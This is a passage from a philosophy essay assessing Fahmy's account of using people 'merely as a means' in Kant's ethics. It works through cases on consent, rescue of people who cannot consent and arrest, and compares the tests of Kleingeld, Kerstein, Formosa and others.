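The weak point is step 2. Kant thought that getting drunk violates a strict duty to oneself, and drunkenness does interfere with the capacity for morality. Suppose a customer wants to celebrate his birthday by getting drunk, and a bartender serves him to earn her wages. If his consent can't permit anything he owes it to himself to avoid, the bartender uses him merely as a means. Most people would believe this of a bartender who exploits an alcoholic, but not of one who serves an ordinary customer on his birthday.

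The idea of harming the capacity for morality is also less precise than it sounds. Fahmy includes a boxing match among the things consent can make permissible, but boxers sometimes suffer permanent brain damage. She could say that the risk is small enough in most fights, or that boxers don't aim to cause such damage. Either answer may be right, but her criterion doesn't specify how much harm or risk is too much.

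Fahmy's other argument concerns disrespect. Kant says that people can demand respect from everyone else and must not forfeit it. Fahmy takes him to mean that they have no authority to release others from the duty to respect them. In the same part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant connects this duty with the ban on using people merely as means and doesn't mention consent. So if an office worker makes fun of a colleague to distract attention from his own mistakes, he uses the colleague merely as a means, even if the colleague is servile enough to agree.

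The evidence is suggestive, but "must not forfeit" could mean only that it is wrong to give up one's claim to respect, not that it is impossible. Fahmy relies on this kind of distinction when she says that someone who lends property to a deceiver can consent but shouldn't. She also acknowledges that Kant doesn't describe ridicule as a way of using people, and Kleingeld classes humiliation and contempt as a different type of wrong from mere use.

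Consent can also change whether a remark is disrespectful in the first place. A teacher who is retiring might ask his colleagues to make fun of him in their speeches. If they do it affectionately, they don't seem to violate a duty he cannot waive, because his invitation makes the jokes part of the celebration rather than mockery. A servile man's agreement doesn't have the same effect. We can tell the two cases apart only if we already have some idea of what respect requires.

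### People who cannot consent

The case of the collapsed jogger raises the opposite problem, because her rescuer acts without her consent and doesn't seem to need it. Fahmy accepts Kerstein's definition of using, so she agrees that the rescuer uses the jogger, but she denies that he violates any duty to the jogger.

Her reason is that we owe different things to people who can't exercise the power to consent or refuse. Kant says that a drunk man is like a mere animal and that people shouldn't treat him as a human being. Fahmy thinks a small child is a better comparison, since neither can act as a competent adult but both have the potential to. We should protect such people from immediate harm and, where possible, help them regain control of their lives, while harming them as little as we can. Someone who finds an unconscious jogger must at least call for help and perhaps stay until it arrives.

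The rescuer therefore gives the jogger what he owes her. A passer-by who leaves her lying there does wrong without using her, so he violates the positive half of the formula rather than the prohibition. A man who assaults someone he finds drugged and unconscious clearly uses his victim merely as a means, because he uses him and violates a duty to him. None of these judgments requires guessing what the jogger or the victim would have agreed to.

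Fahmy and Kleingeld disagree about a man who revives a jogger only to become famous. Kleingeld says he uses the jogger merely as a means because of how he reasons. On Fahmy's definition he seems not to, as long as he gives her proper care and does nothing else to her. Fahmy's definition avoids the awkward result that a man can use someone merely as a means by doing exactly what he ought to do for her. But readers who think the man's contempt for the jogger is itself a way of using her merely as a means will find the definition too lenient.

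Advance refusals also raise a problem for Fahmy's claim that the duty to rescue is consent-insensitive. She says it must be, because the people to whom we owe it can't give valid consent. But the jogger might have signed an order last year refusing resuscitation. If the order is binding, she has released others from the duty in advance, and a duty she can release others from is consent-sensitive. Fahmy mentions such orders but leaves open how much force they have. Fahmy's verdict on the ordinary jogger doesn't depend on the answer, because it requires only that a rescuer owes the jogger help when he has no reason to think she would refuse it.

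The arrest needs a similar clarification. Fahmy says that police officers, judges and jailers have consent-insensitive duties to carry out their official responsibilities. But her definition depends on duties to the person being used, and an officer's duty to make arrests is mainly a duty to the public. Each person ordinarily owes others a duty not to seize them without their consent. So Fahmy also has to claim that a lawful conviction removes the convict's protection against being seized by the police. That claim is reasonable, but it comes from a theory of the state, and the distinction between the two kinds of duty doesn't establish it.

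### Eight correct verdicts

The table applies Fahmy's definition to the standard cases. The middle column gives the moral claim that each verdict needs.

| Case | What we have to know already | Merely as a means? |
|---|---|---|
| False promise | The lender's money is his, and nobody may take it without his valid consent. | Yes |
| Mugging | The passer-by has a claim to her money and to freedom from threats. | Yes |
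| Surgeon | The patient has a claim to his life and organs, even if others need them more. | Yes |
| Mother | Nobody can give another person the rights of an owner over her. | Yes |
| Jogger | We owe emergency care to people who can't consent. | No |
| Competitor | A player has no claim that her opponent let her win. | No |
| Coats | People in public have no claim that others not glance at their clothes. | No |
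| Arrest | The state may imprison the convict, and the officer may use reasonable force. | No |

Unlike any of the other tests, the definition gives the usual verdict in all eight cases. It also implies that the baker who reads his rival's prices doesn't treat her merely as a means, since he doesn't owe her a duty not to compete.

This record is less impressive than it looks, because the verdicts depend almost entirely on the middle column. A utilitarian who believes that the surgeon ought to save the five patients could accept the definition word for word, deny that the surgeon violates a duty to the healthy patient, and conclude that the surgeon doesn't use that patient merely as a means. The definition can't settle this disagreement about the surgeon's duties, because it takes them as given. Under Kleingeld's test, by contrast, the surgeon does use the patient merely as a means, whatever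 else we believe about his duties, because he would operate without the patient's consent.

Fahmy openly accepts that we must know some of our duties before we can apply her account. She compares mere use with wrongful coercion. If a woman felt she had no choice but to give in to a threat, it doesn't follow that anyone wrongfully coerced her. A landlord who threatens to sue a tenant for unpaid rent may leave her with no choice, but he is only demanding what she owes him.

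The account would be circular if it used the ban on mere use to establish the duties that the ban presupposes. It avoids this by deriving those duties from the positive half of the formula, the command to treat humanity as an end. That command forbids, for instance, killing people for optional goals, so someone who uses a person by killing him for such a goal uses him merely as a means.

But this reverses the order in which Kant seems to present his example. His borrower sees at once that he would be using the lender merely as a means, and this is supposed to show him what is wrong with the promise. On Fahmy's account, the borrower must first see that he owes it to the lender not to take his money by deceit. By then he already knows that he shouldn't make the promise, and the thought that he would be using the lender merely as a means gives him no further reason not to make it.

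Fahmy thinks the label "merely as a means" is still worth having because it distinguishes the wrongful use of people from other failures to treat them as ends, such as indifference. This is a fair defence of the category and fits how Kant divides his examples, but accepting it also means accepting much of what Wood said. If Fahmy is right, the formula's closing words help us classify wrongs but not discover them.

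### Whether the other half is more definite

Applying the prohibition then depends on understanding the command to treat humanity as an end. Fahmy follows Thomas Hill, who argues that this command includes the ban on mere use. For Hill, treating humanity merely as a means is treating it as a means without also treating it as an end. This is probably the most natural reading of Kant's sentence, but it gives little help to someone who can't already tell when people are treating one another as ends.

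Mieth and Rosenthal classify the ways in which people fail to treat others as ends. People may treat someone as a mere tool or a mere obstacle, or make harming her their goal. They may also treat her as an irrelevant thing, as a driver does if he speeds through a village without caring whom he endangers. The classification shows that not all wrongdoing is a way of using someone, but Mieth and Rosenthal say that it doesn't yet give a full understanding of what treating people as ends requires.

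These categories are easier to apply once we know that someone has done wrong. A tennis player certainly treats her opponent as an obstacle to the title, but she does wrong only if she treats her opponent as *merely* an obstacle. To decide whether she does, we have to ask what she owes her opponent besides a fair match. "Merely" is as hard to interpret here as in Kant's phrase about means.

Mieth and Rosenthal also cite Kant's remark that a person must serve as the "supreme limiting condition" on everyone's pursuit of their ends. The remark means that other people limit what we may do, but it doesn't specify those limits. Parfit and Kleingeld could both accept the remark, yet they disagree about whether a bystander who drops an unwilling woman from a bridge to save five others uses her merely as a means.

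Fahmy's questions about harming the capacity for morality and repudiating equal standing are more specific. They give clear answers about slavery and servility, but they help much less in deciding how much a seller may charge for water after a storm, or whether a husband may lie to his sister-in-law about a birthday party. For questions about property and law enforcement, Fahmy refers readers to Kant's political philosophy and, like Pallikkathayil, to actual political decisions. So the positive half doesn't supply all the duties needed by itself, and it helps least with the everyday cases that people find hardest to classify.

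### Moral assumptions in the other tests

Fahmy argues that purely descriptive tests of consent fail and that we should stop looking for one that works. But many of the tests she criticises aren't purely descriptive. Papadaki's amended end-sharing test explicitly relies on a right to choose, so anyone who applies it to the hikers needs to know whether a stranger has a right not to be followed.

Formosa's test also presupposes duties. He allows people to use someone without her actual consent if reason requires her to agree. In a passage Fahmy quotes, Formosa explains that the only actions reason requires people to will are those "already covered by perfect duties to oneself" and those required by legitimate political decisions. This gives the officer a reason to ignore the convict's objection only if she already knows that the law she is enforcing is legitimate.

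Some parts of Kleingeld's requirement of genuine consent are easier than others to apply without already knowing our duties. We can often find out whether someone was deceived or too drunk to understand a proposal without taking a position on anyone's rights. It is harder to judge whether a price put unfair pressure on a thirsty man without deciding what the seller owed him. Kleingeld also leaves some arrests unresolved, because she thinks cases less clear than the escaped convict's would first require discussing Kant's republican political theory and his justification of legal coercion.

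Her requirement that the user respect consent "as a matter of moral principle" presupposes the least about what our duties are, even though it looks like the plainest appeal to morality. We can find out whether an employer holds such a principle without deciding whether it is correct, just as a historian can establish that someone fasted for religious reasons without deciding whether the religion is true. We can then reach a verdict from facts about the employer's reasoning and whatever moral judgments we need to decide when consent is genuine.

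Kerstein's combined test comes closest to avoiding moral assumptions, but for that reason it can't clear the baker who undercuts his rival of treating her merely as a means. The obvious correction is to add that the rival has no claim to keep her customers, though the test was designed to work without that sort of fact.
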